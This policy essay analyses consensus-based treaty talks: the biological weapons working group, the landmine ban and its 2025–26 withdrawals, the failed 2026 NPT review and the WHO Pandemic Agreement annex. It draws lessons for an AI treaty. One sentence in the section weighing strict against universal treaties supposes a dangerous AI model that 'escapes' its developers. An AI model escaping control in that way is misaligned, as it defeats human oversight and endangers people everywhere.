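In 2022 the parties set up a working group to strengthen the convention. Its seven topics include compliance and verification (CBW Events, 2026), and it also works by consensus. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports from Geneva, describes the Brazilian chair's colour-coded draft. Green marks text delegations have agreed in formal meetings, yellow marks text agreed in informal ones, and the rest is still open. By the end of the August session, 93.5 percent of the text was green or yellow.

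That figure makes agreement look closer than it is, because under the package rule delegations can still go back on green passages. On the first day in August, some refused in the plenary to confirm wording they had accepted in informal consultations. Iran and Russia had objected at earlier sessions, and the United States raised questions about the phrase "legally-binding" in the section on verification.

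The verification section also commits states to less than Tóth's text did. Delegations have been deciding what a future working group will discuss and whether any arrangements it discusses could be binding. They have postponed the provision, in the sense used earlier for AI clauses. Even so, verification is back on the agenda, and the Brazilian chair gave a new reason for urgency, citing reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses not seen in nature.

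The group's last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, and a review conference follows in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Some delegates have begun privately discussing another forum. One option is the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons and could support investigations of alleged attacks.

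### Landmines: leaving the room

In 1996 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, under which states now discuss autonomous weapons, tightened its rules on landmines but, working by consensus, did not ban them. Canada then hosted a meeting of governments that wanted a ban, and its foreign minister invited them to return in December 1997 to sign one. They finished the text in Oslo that September, under rules that let a two-thirds majority adopt it. The United States asked for changes, including an exception for Korea. The other governments refused, and the United States did not sign.

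The resulting treaty bans the production, use, storage and transfer of antipersonnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or disturbs them. Its first article applies "under any circumstances". A speaker in UN Geneva's *UNIDIR Press conference* (2025) said the drafters took this phrase from the chemical weapons treaty. Article 19 forbids reservations, which let a state join a treaty but exempt itself from part of it. A consensus forum that included the United States, Russia and China would have been very unlikely to agree to either provision.

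The three powers did not join the treaty (Delval and Rogers, *Legality and Reality*, 2026). Russia's western neighbours joined anyway, Lithuania in 2003 and Finland and Poland about a decade later. According to Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025), the treaty had 166 parties by late 2025, and 31 countries had not joined.

Then five parties left the Mine Ban Treaty, citing Russia's invasion of Ukraine. According to MAG, a mine-clearance charity, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to produce mines again. Lebanon joined in the meantime, so 162 countries now belong.

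Ukraine, which cannot legally withdraw during a war, told the UN that it was suspending the treaty instead. The other parties ruled at a meeting in December 2025 that the treaty does not allow this. But they expressed only "regret" about the five withdrawals, and New Zealand complained on behalf of several countries that this wording was too weak. All the states in the forum had accepted the ban, yet they still had trouble agreeing on a strong statement about it.

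Landmines and leftover explosives killed or injured 6,929 people in 2025, the most in five years, according to Rising's *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). More than a quarter of them were in Myanmar, which never joined the Mine Ban Treaty. Russia has used mines widely, and researchers found that Ukraine has used them too. Deminers cleared 163 square kilometres of land in 2025 and destroyed 115,000 antipersonnel mines, according to MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026).

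The treaty also seems to have restrained the United States, which refused to join it. From the 1990s until 2024, the country produced and transferred no antipersonnel mines and used them in only one incident, in Afghanistan in 2002. It also paid more than any other country for mine clearance. Then it sent mines to Ukraine, and in December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth lifted the geographical limits on their use.

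### The 2026 non-proliferation conference

The parties to the NPT meet about every five years to review the treaty and try to adopt a final document by consensus. The conference of April and May 2026 failed to adopt one, as the conferences of 2015 and 2022 had. This time nobody formally blocked the text, because the conference president, Vietnamese ambassador Do Hung Viet, never put it forward for adoption.

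Viet had circulated his first draft unusually early to allow more time for bargaining. Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, thinks this helped bring delegations remarkably close to a deal. Getting that close meant shortening and weakening the text. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the draft shrank from 13 pages to eight over five versions, and that the five nuclear powers worked together to remove specific commitments on disarmament. The deleted language covered a successor to the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, a halt to producing material for bombs, and a pledge not to use nuclear weapons first.

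The first draft referred to maintaining human control over nuclear weapons, which concerns AI directly, but the final draft did not. The American and Chinese presidents had jointly affirmed that principle in November 2024, so it should have been one of the easier sentences to keep. It is not publicly known who wanted it removed. The final draft mentioned discussions on the "risks and benefits" of emerging technologies, but this wording did not commit states to anything.

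The United States tried to remove the language supporting the test ban, but so many states defended it that it stayed in. A clause can therefore survive under consensus if enough delegations care about it and the objector cares more about something else.

In this case the United States cared more about Iran, and insisted on a sentence saying that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Iran rejected the sentence and objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. It appeared to Flatoff and Kimball that Russia had already won the removal of two other paragraphs, on North Korea's weapons and on the occupied Ukrainian power plant at Zaporizhzhia. Viet concluded on the last day that there was no consensus.

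Ambassador Do Hung Viet said he wanted to remain neutral. In Bao Quoc Te's interview *Ambassador Do Hung Viet highlights Vietnam's contributions at 11th NPT Review Conference*, he added that forcing countries to declare a breakdown could have turned the closing session into an exchange of accusations. His decision not to force them kept the session calmer, but it also meant that no government had to openly block a text that nearly all the others could accept. At Copenhagen in 2009, by contrast, everyone could see which five states objected.

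The United States then proposed saving seven paragraphs on improving the review process as a separate decision. Japan supported the idea, but Russia opposed it and China said that nobody could pick one part out of a package. Viet found no consensus for that either, so the conference did not adopt the seven paragraphs, although nobody had objected to their content.

### What each way out saved and cost

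| Text | What its supporters did | What they kept | What it cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test ban, 1996 | Moved a finished text to a body that votes | A ban on explosions of any size, and a working monitoring network | Article XIV came with it, and the treaty is still not in force |
| Landmines, 1997 | Left, and wrote a text among the willing | A ban without exceptions or reservations, in force since 1999 | China, Russia and the United States stayed out, and five states near Russia have left |
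| Biological weapons, 2001 | Stayed, and resumed in 2022 under the same rule | A forum that includes the main powers | Two decades without talks on verification, and still no inspections |
| Non-proliferation, 2026 | The president withdrew the text | A calm ending and the 1968 treaty itself | Every paragraph, including those that nobody opposed |

Moving a finished text to the General Assembly preserved the most content. By then the nuclear powers had negotiated wording they could accept, and all five signed. This route works only when the objector is isolated. If Russia or the United States had objected in 1996 instead of India, 158 votes would not have produced a ban that mattered much.

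The landmine route gives supporters full control over a treaty's wording, but they have to choose it early. In Oslo, the willing states could refuse an American exception because they no longer needed American consent. In the talks on autonomous weapons, the majority stayed under the consensus rule until the talks ended in November 2026. *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reports that the chair of the talks had warned of a "breakaway treaty" in March.

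### Is a strong text worth having without the main powers?

Whether a strict AI treaty without the holdouts is safer than a weak one that includes them depends largely on where the danger comes from. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe is 10 in 1,000, of which 9 come from developers in two powers and 1 from everyone else. A strict treaty without the two powers that eliminated everyone else's risk would lower the total to 9 in 1,000, while a weak treaty that included everyone and cut every risk by a fifth would lower it to 8. The strict treaty would do better only if it led the two powers to cut their own risk by more than a ninth.

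Landmines are a more favourable case than AI, because a country that clears its minefields protects its own people whatever Russia does. Banning dangerous AI models at home does not protect a country from a model that escapes in California or Shenzhen.

Supporters of strong texts can point to their effects on states that never joined, such as American restraint on mines. France never joined the 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, but it stopped such tests after Australia and New Zealand invoked the ban against it at the International Court of Justice in 1973. Reluctant states can also join a strong text later, as China and France joined the NPT. If negotiators weaken a text to win these states' signatures, joining it commits them to less.

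These examples are limited because restraint required states to give up little. France could go on testing underground, and the United States had other weapons that could replace mines. When restraint meant giving up more, the norm broke down. Russia laid mines on a large scale, the United States changed its policy, and five parties bordering Russia decided they could no longer accept the ban. Restraint in AI would require the United States and China to give up a lot from the first day, so a treaty among other countries would probably influence them less than the landmine ban influenced Washington.

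The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons is an even closer parallel, because states without the weapons wrote it about states that have them. No nuclear-armed state has joined. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* (2026) shows that ratifications fell behind those of the other main treaties on weapons of mass destruction about three and a half years after the treaty opened for signature, and have stayed behind. The treaty may still shape opinion over decades, which is a long time to wait for rules on AI.

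The case for a strong text improves if the states that join have leverage over those that don't. The EU's AI Act binds Meta because Meta wants European customers. A coalition that closed its markets to untested models, or that included the countries making the machines and memory for advanced chips, could put pressure on the two powers' companies without their governments' consent. Members of the landmine treaty had no such leverage, because Russia did not depend on selling mines to countries such as Canada. But the two governments could retaliate, and a coalition that feared this might soften its text in advance.

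Everything above also assumes that the weak universal treaty reduces some risk. If it resembles the New Delhi declaration, it reduces none, and even a strict treaty among minor AI powers is better. Before giving up a clause to keep a large state in the talks, governments should therefore ask what that state would do differently under the remaining text. The states that stayed in the biological weapons talks after 2001 did nothing differently as a result for two decades.

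## The WHO Pandemic Agreement

The members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted a treaty on pandemics in May 2025, but no state can sign it until the members finish negotiating an annex on its most disputed part, an exchange of pathogen samples for vaccines. States in the biological weapons talks also postponed their hardest subject, verification, but the 1972 ban stayed in force in the meantime.

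### The bureau and its colours

In December 2021 the World Health Assembly created a negotiating body open to all WHO members. Its six officers, known as the bureau, came one from each of WHO's six regions. Precious Matsoso of South Africa and Roland Driece of the Netherlands were the co-chairs, and the vice-chairs came from Brazil, Egypt, Thailand and Japan. The members asked the bureau to write the zero draft with the secretariat's help, on the understanding that the draft would not commit any member and that the package rule applied. WHO issued the draft on 1 February 2023 (WHO, 2023). According to KEI's *WHO pandemic treaty* (2023), the bureau proposed a first reading in plenary with outside organisations taking part.

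The bureau then rewrote the text and, at the member states' request, produced a full negotiating text in October 2023. Third World Network's *INB Bureau proposes unbalanced draft negotiating text* cites unnamed sources who said that the secretariat had essentially written it and that the bureau's officers had bargained over the final version. The network feared that the text reflected the bargaining strength of six officers more than the discussions among all the member states. Even so, a bureau with officers from every region is harder to capture than a single chair.

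The draft of 24 May 2024, which WHO (2024) sent to the Assembly, shows how delegations tracked their progress. They used the same colours as in the biological weapons talks, with green for initial agreement, yellow for "initial convergence" and no colour for text that had neither. Some bracketed words are labelled "DEL" or "RETAIN" because delegations disagreed about whether to keep them. A note beside the paragraph on sharing samples records its "unyellowing", so at least one delegation had withdrawn its provisional support. The colours show which text is settled but rarely show who objected.

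The negotiators missed a deadline of 10 May 2024. Think Global Health's *Why Pandemic Agreement Negotiations Failed to Land* reports that the chairs conceded on 24 May that they could not finish in time for the World Health Assembly. The Assembly gave them more time. In April 2025 they worked for more than 24 hours without a break but stopped on a Saturday morning without agreeing on one article, on technology transfer, according to the Geneva Graduate Institute's Governing Pandemics Snapshot (2025). They agreed on the full text at 01:57 the following Wednesday.

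### The vote and the American absence

A committee of the Assembly approved the agreement by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions, and the full Assembly adopted it by consensus on 20 May 2025, according to IISD's *WHO Member States Adopt Pandemic Agreement*.

The United States announced in January 2025 that it would leave WHO, and it took no part in the final negotiations. In CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*, the health policy scholar Matthew Kavanagh suggests that its absence might even have helped. But the main American demand remained in the talks. In 2024 the United States had proposed a footnote on technology transfer on "voluntary and mutually agreed terms". A year later, Think Global Health's *Negotiators Finalize Terms for the Pandemic Agreement* reported that Germany and Switzerland, among others, insisted on "mutually agreed" terms.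 The adopted footnote defines these words as "willingly undertaken and on mutually agreed terms".

The United States cannot block the Pandemic Agreement by staying out, as it can the nuclear test ban treaty, because any 60 ratifications will bring the agreement into force. US absence matters more for vaccine supply. Companies will promise doses in contracts with WHO, which American manufacturers could sign, but their government would have no duty under the agreement to let the doses leave the country.

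### Three provisions in three drafts

The zero draft notes that most new infectious diseases start in animals and spill over to people. Prevention at source means reducing that risk on farms, in markets and in the wild. The drafts cover it under One Health, an approach that considers the health of people, animals and the environment together.

| Subject | Zero draft, February 2023 | Draft of May 2024 | Adopted, May 2025 |
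|---|---|---|---|
| Animals and environment | Parties "will" put action on the drivers of disease into their plans, including wildlife trade and land use change | Parties "shall take measures, as appropriate", "subject to the availability of resources" | Same words; national plans must also cover "prevention at source" |
| Research that makes pathogens more dangerous | Each party "shall, as applicable", apply international standards, oversight and reporting | Absent | Absent |
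| Sharing of samples | Each party "shall" send samples to a WHO-coordinated laboratory "within XX hours" | Left to a later instrument; "voluntary" in brackets | Left to the annex |
| Share of products in a pandemic | 20 percent of production for WHO, half of it donated | Rival texts: "at least 20%" and "up to 20%" | Access "targeting 20%", with at least 10 percent donated |

### Prevention at source

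The wording on prevention became firmer during drafting, but it also gained more conditions. In the zero draft, parties "commit" to strengthening surveillance of animals and the environment, with almost no conditions. In the adopted Article 4, each party "shall" develop and carry out prevention and surveillance plans, taking account of national circumstances, in line with national law and subject to available resources. Article 5 leaves more discretion, calling for each party to take the measures "that it considers appropriate". A government could do very little and argue that it had complied. Global Policy Forum's *World Health Assembly 2025* makes the same complaint about most of the agreement's requirements.

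The bureau had already dropped wildlife trade and the other named drivers by October 2023. WHO's negotiating text from that month still committed parties to developing international norms against diseases that jump from animals. In 2024 delegations disagreed about whether an annex or a separate binding instrument should spell out the prevention duties, possibly by 31 May 2026. The adopted text provides for neither and instead requires the conference of the parties to adopt guidelines and other "non-binding measures". Postponement therefore weakened prevention more than it weakened the vaccine exchange, whose annex will be an integral part of the treaty.

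The final round added some substance to the national plans. The 2024 draft had reduced their contents to short headings, but the adopted agreement requires them to cover measures to identify and reduce the risks of contact between people and animals (WHO, 2025). Countries must recognise the importance of livelihoods and food security in these measures, which matters where many people live from livestock or hunting.

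### Laboratories and risky research

The boldest ideas on laboratories came before the zero draft. *Preventing inadvertent laboratory release of pathogens* (2022) is a discussion note by European Commission staff, who stressed that it was not a negotiating position. It sketched articles under which governments would list their laboratories, apply minimum safety standards and report dangerous accidents immediately, and WHO staff would visit the laboratories periodically. The note suggested the rules might cover only certain laboratories, such as those doing "gain of function" experiments, which give a pathogen new abilities. As a precedent, it cited WHO's inspections every two years of the two authorised stores of smallpox virus, in Russia and the United States.

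The zero draft contained a weaker version of the provision, which aimed to prevent accidental release from facilities that alter organisms "to increase their pathogenicity and transmissibility". It also provided that the rules should not create unnecessary administrative hurdles for researchers. This was still a catastrophic-risk provision, because such work could produce a pathogen worse than any found in nature.

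The October 2023 text no longer had this clause. It contained a general duty to strengthen laboratory safety, including against "inadvertent laboratory release". Müller and Behrendt (2024), in *The ‘Negotiating Text’ of the new WHO Treaty on Pandemic Preparedness*, noted that it did not mention gain-of-function research. By May 2024 all that remained of the general duty was an item in a list, "laboratory biological risk management". The adopted text adds training and safe transport but does not restore the words about accidental release. Under its article on research, parties are to promote "accelerating innovative research and development" in line with applicable safety rules.

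The clause on risky research thus disappeared during the bureau's rewriting, before delegations began marking the text in colour. No public document shows who wanted it removed. The countries with the most advanced laboratories had an obvious reason to dislike oversight, and developing countries had little reason to push for a clause that brought them neither vaccines nor money. A rule on dangerous AI research would be vulnerable for the same reasons, since few governments host such research and the others would gain nothing immediate from the rule.

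### Samples in return for vaccines

Vaccine makers need samples of a new virus, or at least its genetic sequence, and the outbreak may start in a country that cannot afford the vaccine. Under the zero draft, governments would send samples to WHO's laboratory network and publish the sequences, and anyone who received a sample would sign an agreement to share the benefits. To stop companies from claiming that they had never used a sample, the draft treated producing any pandemic vaccine as use of the pathogen.

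The link weakened in later drafts. In 2023 it remained only as optional language, according to Health Policy Watch's *Updated Pandemic Accord Draft Sees Watered Down Text on Publicly-Funded R&D*. Patnaik's *Next Draft of The Pandemic Agreement Will Likely Have No Fund* described an internal bureau draft that had no binding obligations on the exchange and left the details to the conference of the parties.

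The adopted Article 12 restores the firm number. Each participating company would aim to give WHO rapid access to 20 percent of the doses it makes during a pandemic, with at least half of those free and the rest affordable. Think Global Health calls the 20 percent share a central demand of the African states. The countries with vaccine industries most wanted a time limit for sending samples, but the text sets none. For health emergencies short of a pandemic, it offers only "options" for access to products.

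The negotiators moved the rest to an annex because they could not settle it in time. They still disagreed about which pathogens the system should cover, what the contracts should contain and how to trace genetic sequences through open databases. They also had to make the system consistent with the Nagoya Protocol, an agreement on countries' rights over their genetic resources. Each of these questions affects who pays. The annex to the fish stocks agreement set out technical guidelines and was ready when states adopted the treaty, but the pandemic annex contains much of the bargain.

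Two sentences in the treaty protect that bargain over samples and vaccines. Article 31 lets states sign only after the Assembly has adopted the annex (The World and Japan Database, 2025). Article 12 requires all parts of the exchange to start at the same time, so nobody can collect samples first and leave vaccines for later.

### The annex in 2026

The Assembly gave a new working group, again with a bureau of six, until May 2026 to finish the annex. In March, Third World Network complained that the bureau's latest text ignored extensive proposals from developing countries. On 1 May the group admitted that it was not ready. Health Policy Watch reported that all WHO members supported an extension and that some wanted a new way of working (*Member States Support Extending Talks on Pandemic Agreement Annex, Propose New ‘Method’*). The deadline moved to the Assembly of May 2027, or to a special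 session in 2026 if possible. The South Centre (2026), an organisation of developing countries, argued that the talks could have ended sooner if they had been based on those countries' proposals.

*WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that in September delegates were still discussing what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential" and whether to exclude influenza, and had not settled which laboratories and databases would take part. The delegations that spoke to Ramakrishnan saw convergence and no reason to rush. *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (Health Policy Watch, 2026) reports that one of the original agreement's architects disagreed and warned that month about the effects of delay.

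The latest round, from 2 to 13 November, went better. Anne-Claire Amprou, France's ambassador for global health, joined the group's leadership. Tovar da Silva Nunes, the Brazilian ambassador who co-chairs the group, reported considerable progress on both samples and benefits (News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026)). But WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) now sets a target of May 2027. Countries therefore cannot sign the agreement yet, and once it opens for signature it will still need 60 ratifications.

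### Did postponement save the treaty?

Kavanagh's remarks support the view that it did. He thought the agreement might be the best possible outcome while the American government seemed intent on dismantling global health work, if the rest of the world could come together. Later events strengthen his case. Nineteen months after agreeing on the main text, negotiators still have not finished the annex, so they could hardly have finished it in the last weeks of April 2025. If they had insisted on finishing it then, they would probably have had no treaty text at all.

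However, postponing the terms of the exchange was not enough to secure agreement. The May 2024 draft had already left them to a later instrument, but the talks failed, and negotiators needed another eleven months to settle their other disputes.

The opposing view emphasizes the cost of prevention. Chatham House's *The Pandemic Agreement may weaken, rather than strengthen multilateralism* (2025) describes many of the requirements, including One Health, as expensive and politically sensitive, and warns that the agreement could become merely symbolic. Poorer countries would have to monitor farms and forests for new viruses, partly to protect people elsewhere, and vaccines were the clearest benefit they would get in return. Health Policy Watch's *What's New in the Latest Draft Pandemic Agreement?* explains that a working exchange would reinforce the articles on surveillance. On this reading,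 the negotiators settled the costly duty but not what poorer countries would receive for it.

In the worked example of five states, State E accepted a text at 5 instead of 2 because it would receive a benefit worth 3 points. If the others only promise the benefit for later, and E thinks there is an even chance of getting it, the promise is worth 1.5 points and E accepts nothing above 3.5. The ban on early signature solves this problem because E can approve a text at 5 and wait to see the benefit before it commits itself. But until the annex is ready, all five states have 0.

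The duty and the benefit therefore remain linked in law, since neither can take effect without the other, but the negotiators bargained over them separately. Poorer countries have already agreed to the wording on prevention and can no longer easily trade it for better terms in the annex, though they can still refuse to sign. Richer countries have also made a concession, because the 10 percent donation is already in the main text. Both sides have a reason to finish, but a government that cares little about surveillance abroad can accept the delay.

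An AI agreement might contain a similar trade, in which countries accept testing and inspection in return for access to computing power. Its drafters could copy the fixed share in the main text and the rule that both halves of the trade start together. Also copying the ban on early signature would be a large risk, because no safety duty would take effect until the money was settled. To cover this gap in the pandemic treaty, the Assembly's resolution "urges" governments to follow the relevant provisions "on a voluntary basis" if a pandemic starts before the treaty enters into force.
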